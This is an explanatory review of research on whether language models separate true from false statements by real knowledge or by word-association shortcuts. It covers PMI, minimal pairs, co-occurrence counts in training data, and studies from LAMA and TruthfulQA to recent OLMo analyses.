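# Unusual and implausible test sentences as a check on word-association shortcuts in language models

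## How word co-occurrence can answer a true-or-false question

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which many people now ask factual questions, are language models with further training. To find out what a model has learned about the world, researchers often give it short statements, some true and some false, and record how well it separates them. A model might mark "Deserts are dry" as true because it has learned that fact, or only because the words "desert" and "dry" appear near each other in a lot of text. A program that had stored nothing except such word pairings would also mark the sentence as true. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right answer on a test without the ability the test should measure.

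A natural way to block this shortcut is to test a model with sentences that nobody is likely to have written, so that it has no word pairings to rely on. How well this can work depends on how models learn the pairings and on which sentences count as unusual.

### What prediction rewards

In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the first stage of training as a guessing game in which the model gets the start of a passage and guesses the next word. The training program then supplies the real word and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make that word more probable in that context. After billions of rounds, this produces a base model, which can continue text and has had no other training. Developers usually follow this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions and commands paired with suitable responses.

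Language models learn to predict words from text that nobody has labeled true or false. But people write about things more or less as they are, so true statements about familiar things tend to contain words that have often appeared together. For example, someone describing a desert will tend to mention sand and drought. Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other, and association is their tendency to appear together more often than their separate frequencies predict.

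Word associations can carry a surprising amount of real information, including roughly where places are. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, lists of numbers that summarise which other words a given word tends to appear with. The study represented each place name by the plain average of its words' vectors, without using a language model. A simple linear formula applied to these averages predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The same method had earlier reached about 0.9 when applied to the internal activity of the language model Llama-2, which clearly contained more information about location than the word vectors did.

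Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 snapshots of models during training. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words just before it, and how similar its meaning is to the surrounding text. This supports the claim that a model can get very good at predicting the next word from simple regularities like these. It doesn't show that 98% of what a model knows is association. Most words in ordinary prose don't depend on a fact, so the other 2% could easily contain the difference between a model that has the facts and one that doesn't. The largest model in the study, at 12 billion parameters, is also small by current standards.

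There is more direct evidence that training can teach a model which words occur together without teaching it the fact they express. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained existing models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. Some models were trained on plain statements of the facts in ten different wordings. Others were trained on passages that gave each of several cities a colour and then named the colour of the capital, so that no city appeared with the country more often than the others. After training on the plain statements, the models gave "Copperton" a high probability following "The capital city of Andoria is", and nearly the same probability following "The capital city of Andoria is not". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way answered every simple question correctly but only 38.8%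 of questions that required combining two facts. When trained on the indirect passages, it answered 92.5% of the two-fact questions correctly. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for well-known facts, because it used small amounts of artificial text, while ordinary training exposes a model to the same fact in far more varied settings.

Training a model to predict text also gives it some incentive to track truth itself. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) starts from the idea that false statements cluster. It reports that in a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood in a text can therefore predict the rest slightly better. The incentive looks weak, since only about 2% of the mentions were false, but it means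 we can't infer from the training task alone that a model has learned only word associations.

### Putting a number on association

The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For two words a and b,

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

where p(a) is the share of sentences that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. The product p(a) × p(b) is how often the two would meet if each were scattered through the text independently of the other. A PMI of 0 means that they meet exactly that often, and each further point means a doubling.

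Suppose that in a collection of a million sentences, "desert" appears in 2,000, "dry" in 5,000 and "wet" in 4,000. By chance, "desert" and "dry" would appear together in 0.002 × 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 10 sentences. If they appear together in 200, that is 20 times chance, and their PMI is log₂ 20, or about 4.3. "Desert" and "wet" would appear together in 8 sentences by chance. If they do appear together in 8, the ratio is 1 and their PMI is 0.

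*Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1989) introduced the measure to the study of language as a cheaper alternative to asking thousands of people which word "doctor" brings to mind. Church and Hanks counted pairs within a five-word window rather than a sentence, and kept track of which word came first. As a very rough rule of thumb, they found pairs scoring above 3 interesting and pairs below 3 mostly not. They also ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer, because scores for rare pairs are mostly noise. This matters a good deal for unusual sentences. Suppose that "lighthouse" occurs in 100 of the million sentences and "violin" in 150. Chance predicts 0.015 shared sentences, so finding none is expected and doesn't show whether the words co-occur less often than chance predicts. But if one novelist put a violin in a lighthouse, that single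 sentence would give the pair a PMI of about 6, well above that of "desert" and "dry".

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a proof that word-embedding models, the simple programs that produce static word vectors, learn the main structure of a table approximately equal to the PMI of every pair of words. At least for these models, training on text is close to learning PMI, though large language models do much more than this.

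### A scorer with nothing but associations

A program with only a table of PMI values could judge whether a statement is true by looking up its two main content words. It would output "true" if their PMI is above 3 and "false" otherwise, including when the pair is too rare to score. Whether its answer is correct would depend on both whether the statement is true and whether its words are associated.

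| Kind of statement | Example | PMI (invented counts) | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, associated | Deserts are dry | 4.3 | true | yes |
| False, associated | The capital of Australia is Sydney | 6.6 | true | no |
| True, unassociated | A lighthouse is heavier than a violin | too rare to score | false | no |
| False, unassociated | A violin is heavier than a lighthouse | too rare to score | false | yes |

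In many simple tests, the true statements use words that often appear together and the false ones don't, because the easiest way to make a statement false is to swap in a word that doesn't fit, as in "Deserts are wet." A scorer that relies only on word co-occurrence gets every item on such a test right.

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) tested a real program of this kind on multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The program used a web collection of 50 billion words to compute the PMI between every phrase in the question and every phrase in an answer option, then chose the option with the highest average. Asked which property of air a barometer measures, it picked pressure, since "barometer" and "pressure" occur together unusually often. Asked which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking, it missed luster, because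 "mineral" has strong ties to wrong options such as hardness. The program scored 77.82% on the questions labelled Easy and 2.03% on those labelled Challenge. Neither score measures its overall accuracy, because Clark and colleagues built the Challenge set out of questions that this program and a text-search program had both got wrong. Across the two sets combined, the program answers about 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The exam-taking system Aristo still had a PMI component after language models had replaced several of its other parts, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019).

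The scorer fails outright on false statements whose words are associated. The Sydney example uses invented counts of 3,000 sentences for "Australia", 1,000 for "Sydney" and 300 for both. If Canberra, the real capital, appears in 200 sentences and shares 60 of them with "Australia", its PMI is also 6.6, so the scorer labels the statement true for either city. A program that used raw co-occurrence would do worse and rank Sydney above Canberra, 300 to 60. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found errors of this type in real models, using counts from the models' training text. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that other statistical ties, such as the one between surname and nationality, similarly lead to confident false answers across a wide range of leading models.

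Current models are far better than any PMI table, but word associations can still mislead them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, presumably because short distances go with walking in most text, even though the car needs to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions with a tempting cue of this kind, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a companion test about pairs of similar scientists, models often chose the wrong person even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues designed the questions as traps, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter such errors. The tempting cues in the everyday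 questions came from a survey of which words people associate, so the link to frequency in training text is an inference.

True statements whose words aren't associated are more common than one might expect, because people rarely write down what everyone can see. Researchers call this reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) studied it through the colours of objects, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes how text also over-represents unusual events, because those are the ones worth telling. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colours of things, and concluded that very large models can overcome some of the bias that comes from local co-occurrence. Whether a low PMI is evidence about plausibility seems to be an open question. *The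 Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that high PMI goes with relatedness and raises the question of whether the inverse holds. It doesn't hold for lighthouses and violins, because their weights differ enormously but people don't write about the difference.

On a test made up entirely of unassociated statements, the scorer outputs "false" every time. If half the statements are false, it scores 50%, the same as guessing. If nine in ten are false, it scores 90%, even though it still has no information about the weight of anything. Unusual test sentences therefore remove the scorer's advantage only if the test has the right mix of true and false statements. AUC, which many studies report instead of accuracy, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with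 ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A scorer that gives every statement the same score has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the mix.

### Four things that "unusual" can mean

The lighthouse sentence is unusual in one specific way. Researchers have used "unusual" in at least three other senses, and each kind of unusual sentence affects the word-association shortcut quite differently.

Using rare words is the easiest way to make a test sentence unusual, but it may not weaken word association at all. Suppose that "xerophyte", a plant adapted to dry conditions, occurs in 10 of the million sentences and "aridity" in 50, and that 6 sentences contain both. Their PMI is then about 13.5, three times that of "desert" and "dry". Technical terms often have a high PMI because the few texts that use one specialist word also use related ones. Replacing plain words with obscure ones may therefore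 give the scorer a stronger cue.

Rare phrasing leaves the co-occurrence cue roughly unchanged. "Dry is what deserts are" is an odd sentence, but it still contains "desert" and "dry", so a PMI table gives the same result as it does for the usual phrasing. The probability of the whole sentence does change. Sentences with rare words and sentences with rare phrasing are both low-frequency, but that label doesn't indicate whether they are true.

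A scorer that relies on word co-occurrence has little evidence to use when a fact is rarely discussed. "A lighthouse is heavier than a violin" uses ordinary words in an ordinary construction, and only the comparison is uncommon.

A sentence is implausible because of what it describes. People judge it unlikely that a man would bite a dog, but it has happened, and the words "man", "bite" and "dog" have long appeared together, partly because the event would be news. An implausible sentence can therefore be true and contain many associated words. Read literally, an impossible sentence such as "The violin married the lighthouse" describes something that cannot happen. A test that used only impossible sentences as its false items would raise a different worry, that a model could reject them just for being strange.

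### Reading a judgement off a model

A PMI table has one output. A language model offers several places to look for a judgement, and association affects them differently.

In the oldest method, researchers don't ask the model a question but compare the probabilities it gives two sentences, and count the more probable one as its choice. A sentence's probability is the product of the model's word-by-word predictions. If a model gives "Deserts" a probability of 0.001 as the first word, "are" 0.2 after that and "dry" 0.1 after that, then "Deserts are dry" has a probability of 0.00002. If "wet" has a probability of 0.005 as the last word instead, "Deserts are wet" has a probability of 0.000001. Each further word lowers the product, so long sentences tend to be less probable than short ones. Many studies therefore use perplexity, which corrects for length. For a sentence of n words, perplexity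 is the n-th root of one divided by the sentence's probability, so a higher value means a less expected sentence. It is about 37 for "Deserts are dry" and 100 for "Deserts are wet".

A sentence's probability depends on more than whether it is true. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) point out that it also depends on how common the words are and how many paraphrases the sentence has, since paraphrases split the probability between them. The standard way to control for this is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in only one respect, one correct and one not. The lighthouse sentence and its swapped version are a strong example because they contain exactly the same words, which cancels any difference in word frequency. Ivanova and colleagues also pair each sentence with two contexts, so that each version is correct in one of them.

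Another method is to give the model the beginning, "Deserts are", and compare the probabilities of "dry" and "wet" as the next word. When the two sentences differ only in their last word, this is the same comparison as before, because the probabilities of the earlier words cancel. Association can influence this comparison most directly, since "desert" is in the context. Zhang and colleagues' check with "is" and "is not" can detect this influence, because a model that relies on association alone will favour the same word after both.

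A researcher can also ask the model directly by writing "Is the following statement true or false?" and adding the statement. The researcher then either takes the model's written answer or compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same technique for deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Word association affects the answer less directly here, because "true" has no special association with deserts. The drawback is that the model must follow the instruction, which a base model may do badly, so a wrong answer can result from the question's format as well as from missing knowledge.

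*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of using a language model's probabilities to tell true statements from false ones, in eight languages with about 6,000 statements each. In English, perplexity alone had an AUC of 0.72, meaning that in about 72% of random pairs of one true and one false statement, the true one was less surprising to the model. The probability of the answer "true" had an AUC of 0.62, which rose to 0.74 when it was weighed against the probability of "false". The best English result, 0.78, came from comparing a statement's probability as an example of a factual claim with its probability as an example of a non-factual one. Both probabilities are for the same words, so the effects of rare vocabulary or clumsy wording should largely cancel. In Hindi, perplexity fell to 0.56, barely above chance, and this comparison fell to 0.58.

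Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. A probe can detect information that the model's answers don't reflect, but it can also succeed for the wrong reason. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors, without a language model, separated sentences about pain from closely matched sentences about other things with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. That study didn't test truth, but a truth probe could have the same problem. A probe trained on "Deserts are dry" and "Deserts are wet" may have learned to detect associated words. The swapped lighthouse sentences would expose this, at least in the simplest case. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it is identical for both sentences, and a classifier that uses only this average can't tell which one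 is true.

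## Capital cities and the counts of words in training text

Researchers can check whether real models use this shortcut when they recall facts if they can search the models' training text. They count how often the two key words of a fact appear together, then see whether a model does better on facts with high counts. Kang and Choi did this in 2023 with four models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection.

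### Counting pairs in the Pile

The test facts came from LAMA, a standard collection in which each fact links a subject to an object through one of 41 relations, such as capital, place of birth or owner. A template turns the fact into a sentence with the object missing, such as "The capital of Canada is", and the model passes if it ranks the right object first. Kang and Choi set aside 20,662 facts for later training and tested the models on the other 8,856. For each subject and candidate answer, they counted the documents in the Pile that contained both. A document can be long, so this count includes pairs that only appear far apart.

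The first test used only the counts, without a language model. A program picked the candidate that shared the most documents with the subject, and it got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J, the largest of the four models. Both could choose only among words that were the right answer to some question of the same type, which made the task easier.

The models' accuracy fell as the right answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents that named the subject. Larger models scored higher overall but showed the same decline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also showed this decline, although Kang and Choi had to use the Pile in place of the models' actual training text, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

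GPT-J wrongly completed "Tim Mitchell was born in" with London, which appears with his name in 246 documents. The right answer, Detroit, appears with his name in 19. In 38% of all GPT-J's errors, the word it gave appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did.

| Share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer (average) | Share that contain GPT-J's wrong answer (average) | Errors in which the wrong answer had the higher count |
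|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |

Much of the pattern in the last column is arithmetic. No word can appear in more than 100% of the subject's documents, so the first row has to be 0%. When the right answer appears in only 1% of them, almost any sensible wrong answer will have a higher count. The middle column is more informative, because it shows that even for the rarest facts, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in about a quarter of the subject's documents, so it wasn't choosing words at random. But in the other 62% of its errors, the right answer had a count at least as high as the word GPT-J chose. A program that only counted pairs wouldn't make those errors, so something else must have caused them.

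The best-known example from this work is invented. A figure at the start of the paper shows a model naming Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" appears with "Toronto" in 246 documents and with "Ottawa" in only 19. Kang and Choi call the example hypothetical, and its two numbers match the real counts for Tim Mitchell with London and Detroit. Zhang and colleagues later cited the Toronto answer as if models had given it.

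Kang and Choi also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on the 20,662 facts raised scores on the test facts considerably, but accuracy still depended on the counts. Even on the facts they had just been trained on, the models did worst where the pair was rare in the Pile. Kang and Choi then removed the 10%, 30% or 50% of the fine-tuning facts with the strongest co-occurrence. GPT-J learned the remaining rare facts better when they removed the half with the strongest co-occurrence than when they removed half at random, but it did worse on the frequent ones. Removing the high co-occurrence facts made almost no difference on facts outside the fine-tuning set. This is partly to be expected, because nobody can work out one person's birthplace from another's. The fine-tuning could still have weakened GPT-J's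 general tendency to choose words with high counts, but there is no sign that it did.

### Frequent pairs are also well-taught facts

All evidence of this kind faces a serious objection. If two words appear together in thousands of documents, many of those documents probably state the fact that connects them. A model that learned only from statements of fact, and ignored word association, would still do best on the facts it had read most often. We'd therefore expect higher accuracy on frequent pairs with or without a shortcut.

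Other researchers use the same count, the number of times a subject and object appear together, to estimate how often the training text states a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) do this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, as do Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. Kang and Choi also rely partly on this link, since they justify counting pairs by noting that a sentence with both words often states the fact.

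GPT-J's errors are somewhat better evidence, because in those cases the false answer has the higher count. But a model that never learned where Tim Mitchell was born has to guess, and a large city is a reasonable guess. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to change the association without changing what the model has learned about the fact.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, had already tried this by changing the question. They mainly tested BERT, an early model that fills a gap in a sentence. In one experiment they added "not" to LAMA sentences and checked whether the model's first choice stayed the same. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the largest group of facts, the first choice stayed the same for 45% of sentences with the larger version of BERT, and for 89% with a version of an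 older model, ELMo. The rate for facts about capitals was among the lower ones, at 23% for BERT, which tended to complete "The capital of X is not" quite sensibly, with words such as "listed" or "known".

Kassner and Schütze's own experiments revealed a weakness in this test. They trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It learned about 90% of the sentences in its training text but completed only about 20% of new ones correctly. After they fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it labeled every new sentence correctly. A model can therefore fail on negated sentences because it hasn't learned how "not" works, even if it has learned the facts. The same problem arises when researchers use negated facts to check truth probes.

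Their second experiment put a misleading word before the question, as in "Talk? Birds can". They used only questions that BERT had answered correctly without the extra word, so a missing fact could not explain the errors. In the largest group, of 7,034 facts, BERT got 22% of the answers wrong after a random word and 60% wrong after a word it had ranked highly as a wrong answer to the same question. With 20 neutral sentences between that word and the question, it still got 41% wrong. The figure was 30% for facts about capitals and 99.5% for one set of birthplaces.

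These results show that a related word can override a fact the model can otherwise recall. Copying from the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because random words had a much smaller effect. But the misleading word was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that counts in the training text have the same effect. BERT is also far weaker than current models.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, looked for cases where the training text favours a false answer. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. For example, the largest GPT-3 model answered that if you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could look things up. Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 reliably got right, so the 58%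 doesn't measure general accuracy. The score also dates from 2021 and doesn't describe current models.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size, as we'd expect if models that learn human text better also learn human mistakes better. Lin and colleagues checked this by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference.

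TruthfulQA shows that a model can learn something false because people often write it. This differs somewhat from the word-association shortcut, because a model that has read about mirrors and bad luck many times may have learned the superstition as a claim, the same way it learns true claims. The test can distinguish a model that repeats common claims from one that gives true answers, but it can't show whether a false answer comes from a word association or a learned falsehood.

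### Equal teaching with different associations

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues with the invented country of Andoria answers the objection most directly. No model had seen the facts before, and the training text stated each of them in the same number of ways, so no fact was better taught than another. To find out what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues used two ratios:

comparison ratio = p("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city after the same words)

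negation ratio = p("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Suppose a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.9 after "is" and 0.85 after "is not", and gives another city 0.001 after "is". Its comparison ratio is 900, which suggests that it knows the fact, but its negation ratio is only about 1.06. Both ratios should be high if a model has learned the fact. In models trained on plain statements, only the comparison ratio was high, while in models trained on the indirect passages, both were. The two groups started out as the same models, so a general inability to handle "not" can't explain the difference.

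Other tests gave similar results. On multiple-choice questions about the facts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 58.2% after training on plain statements and 98.8% after training on indirect passages. A 70-billion-parameter version scored 42.5% and 100%, so a larger model didn't solve the problem, although Zhang and colleagues used a lighter training method for it.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where the network stored the two kinds of learning. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they undid the new training a few layers at a time to see which answers disappeared. After training on plain statements, simple answers depended on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After training on indirect passages, both kinds of answer depended on the lowest third. The researchers concluded that the middle layers store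 co-occurrence and the lower layers store factual association.

They used this to improve the training. After training Llama on plain statements, they reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier values and trained it again on the same text. Its multiple-choice score rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and its score on questions that combine two facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. But training only the lower layers from the start didn't help, probably because the model then stored co-occurrences there instead. So where a model stores something it has learned doesn't reliably show whether it is a fact or a co-occurrence.

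The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training teaches models an association without the fact. The indirect passages are also small puzzles, because the reader has to match a colour to a city. They may have given the models practice in combining information as well as teaching them the facts.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* describes a related experiment that varied a misleading association while keeping the amount of exposure to each person constant. The training text described 10,000 invented people in 50 ways each, and the experimenters controlled how strongly a surname predicted details such as a birth city. As this association became stronger, the models recalled fewer facts about people they had been trained on, at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Differences in exposure can't explain the decline. It is a little puzzling, because guessing from the surname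 should usually give the right answer when the association is strong. The models had also learned to answer "I don't know" about people outside the training text, which may have affected their recall.

### Newer models with open training text

Since 2025, several groups have repeated the count analysis on newer models, many of them using OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training text. Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads, and counted each time a subject and object appeared in the same training passage. Across 24 relations, the average count had a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect) with how well a simple linear formula could reproduce the step from subject to object inside the model. How well the formula worked had a correlation of 0.74 with OLMo's accuracy.

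High accuracy didn't always require a high count. OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports a weaker link for the newer OLMo 3, where pair counts had a correlation of 0.46 with a similar measure of linear structure, compared with 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. The two studies used different measures, so we can't conclude that the link is weaker in newer models.

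Liu and colleagues tested an earlier OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of the pair count and the probability that the model recalled the fact. A simple rule predicted that the model would recall an English fact if its words appeared together in at least 108 documents. The rule was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts with counts below the cutoff for that language. Liu and colleagues attributed most such cases to transfer from English, in which a model can recall a fact in one language partly because it learned it in another.

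Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, repeated the analysis of errors, using Wikipedia to estimate the counts. They asked six models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. In 20% to 40% of ChatGPT's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did, which is close to Kang and Choi's 38%. In 40% to 70% of its errors, the wrong answer was the more famous of the two. Fame seems to matter most when a model knows little. On the basketball questions, where accuracy was lowest, ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same few well-known cities.

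Co-occurrence still influences more recent models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* also tested GPT-5 and three other models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models were more confident, and more consistent over ten attempts, when the words in the question and in their answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, even if the answer was wrong. This is a correlation, and it concerns the models' confidence rather than how often they are right.

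How often a topic appears in training text matters, as well as how often two words appear together. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recall academic references. Across 16 models, model size and the amount of training text on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall. This fits the idea that models learn best what appears most often in their training text, and it can be explained without a word-pair shortcut.

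If models relied only on pairs of words, they should fail to recall a fact about a person whenever the question uses a rare name for that person. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 models with 14,672 facts, using alternative names from Wikipedia. Some answers did depend on the name. One model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. But accuracy often depended on how frequently the person appeared under any name, not just the one in the question. This suggests that the models connect different names for the same person, which a table of word pairs can't do.

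A model can also get a rare fact right through a different shortcut, so a low pair count doesn't guarantee that a correct answer reflects knowledge. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) describes checks for several such shortcuts. One check looks for answers that already appear in the question, as in LAMA's "Platonism is named after", where the first word contains "Plato". Another prompts the model for the city or country where a person's name is common, to see whether it could have guessed a birthplace from the name alone.

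The most informative of the newer experiments changed the training text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo's training text. This experiment concerns the frequency of single names rather than pairs, but the same objection about well-taught facts applies.

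Chan and colleagues trained small models of 163 million parameters and found that they went through up to three stages. The models first chose the more common name, then favoured the name in a certain position in the question, and finally, with enough examples of the task, chose the right answer. When Chan and colleagues selected training text in which all the countries were about equally common, the first stage became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. This is evidence that frequency causes the shortcut, although selecting the text also changed the topics it covered.

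The same stages appeared in OLMo 2 models trained on ordinary text. Early in training, name frequency best predicted the 32-billion-parameter model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller of two things. The more common name is usually wrong in those nine, so partial knowledge of the facts can't easily explain that pattern there. This model began to answer questions about country areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion, while the two smaller models never did. Late in training, the small experimental models still showed some frequency effect, answering more accurately when the right answer was also the more common name.

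## Choosing a word and judging a sentence

In tests such as LAMA, a model supplies the missing word of a fact. The right word often appears near the subject in ordinary text, so the model may find it by word association. An obvious remedy is to give the model the complete sentence and ask whether it is true. "True" and "false" have no special tie to apples or capital cities, so word association shouldn't favour either answer directly. But few experiments have tested models on the same facts in both formats, and the one designed to test this idea failed because of a programming error.

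### Red apples and blue apples

In 2023 Robert Huben ran two small studies on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, mainly to find out whether a model that has given wrong answers will go on to give more of them. In the first study, GPT-3.5 had to complete simple statements by choosing one of two words, as in "Apples are (red/blue)". Before each question, it saw between zero and ten other questions, each followed by a wrong answer. Huben combined these with ten versions of the instructions. One version added nothing. Some told the model to answer correctly, to answer incorrectly, or to be consistent with its earlier answers, and others told it that it had an IQ of anything from 100 to 1,000. He collected 10,650 answers, about 100 for each combination.

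Earlier wrong answers seemed to have little effect on GPT-3.5. Its error rate never went above 14%, even after ten of them, unless the instructions told it to answer incorrectly. Huben's *Study 1b Pre-registration* (2023) suggests that the format had made the questions too easy, because "red" is much more likely than "blue" to appear in a sentence about apples. In the second study, the model therefore had to reply "True" or "False" to a complete statement, such as "Apples are blue". Huben predicted that it would make more errors in this format and that earlier wrong answers would have a much stronger effect.

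The error rate stayed below 8% under every version of the instructions except the one that asked for wrong answers. Huben concluded that the preference for correct answers was not just word association, but he later retracted the study after finding a serious bug in his code. A chat model receives a conversation as messages, each labelled with who wrote it. The code had labelled the earlier wrong answers as system messages, which normally carry the developer's instructions, instead of as the model's own replies.

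Huben fixed the bug and reran the first study, with very different results. Under seven of the ten versions of the instructions, the error rate stayed near zero after one or two wrong answers, then climbed steadily to about 70% after ten. It passed 90% after only four when the instructions told the model to be consistent with its earlier answers, and also when they told it to choose at the start between a character who is always right and one who is always wrong.

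"Red" is as closely associated with apples after ten wrong answers as before, so association can't fully determine which word GPT-3.5 chooses. The corrected result still doesn't show that the model was using knowledge, because a model could answer wrongly on purpose either by recalling the colour of apples and giving the other option or by giving the less associated word.

Huben doesn't seem to have published corrected data for the true-or-false version. The correction also removed much of the reason for running that version, which was meant to explain persistent accuracy that the bug had mostly caused. The bug can't have affected the runs with no earlier answers, since these had nothing to mislabel, and GPT-3.5 made few errors in those runs in either format. But the statements were so easy that we can infer little from this about how the model found the answers.

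### What the format changes

Even sound data showing high accuracy in both formats wouldn't have ruled out word association. When the model judges a sentence, the answer word is no longer associated with the subject, but "apples" and "blue" are both still in the statement. A program that only looks up PMI values would score perfectly in both of Huben's formats without any knowledge of what colour things are.

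A language model can make the same kind of error. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes a test borrowed from research on human memory. A model is given a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and is then asked whether the list included a related word that wasn't on it, such as "sleep". The models combine attention, which can look back at the exact words, with a recurrent part, which keeps a compressed running summary. With only the recurrent part in use, four models wrongly answered "yes" for 45% to 99% of these related words. In three of the four, the rate for unrelated words was 10% or less. The word "yes" isn't especially associated with "sleep", so the association must have affected the answer through the words in the prompt. The rates don't apply to ordinary true-or-false tests, because the questions were about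 lists rather than facts and the models were working without attention, their most accurate form of memory.

There is also evidence that truth judgements can use more than association. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics* (2026) compares properties that help make something what it is, such as an airplane's wings, with properties that are merely common, such as its passengers. Text links both to the word "airplane". In six older models, the similarity between word representations hardly separated the two kinds of property after controlling for how common each property is. GPT-3.5's truth ratings barely separated them either, but GPT-4's did clearly. The older models weren't asked for truth ratings, so GPT-4's better result could come from the model rather than from the use of truth ratings.

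Srey and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison because they scored the same statements in both ways. Weighing the probability of "true" against that of "false" separated true from false statements better than perplexity did in all eight languages, with average AUCs of 0.69 and 0.64 respectively. The advantage was small in English and larger in Hindi. This suggests that the answer to a direct question contains some information that the sentence's probability doesn't. This information isn't necessarily free of word association, which can influence both measures.

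### False sentences about facts that models answer correctly

The most detailed comparison of judging and writing is in *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models know what isn't true, for example that lions don't live in the ocean. The paper calls such facts negative knowledge, and people rarely write them down. The test used 4,000 items from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Half were true, such as birds being able to fly, and half were false.

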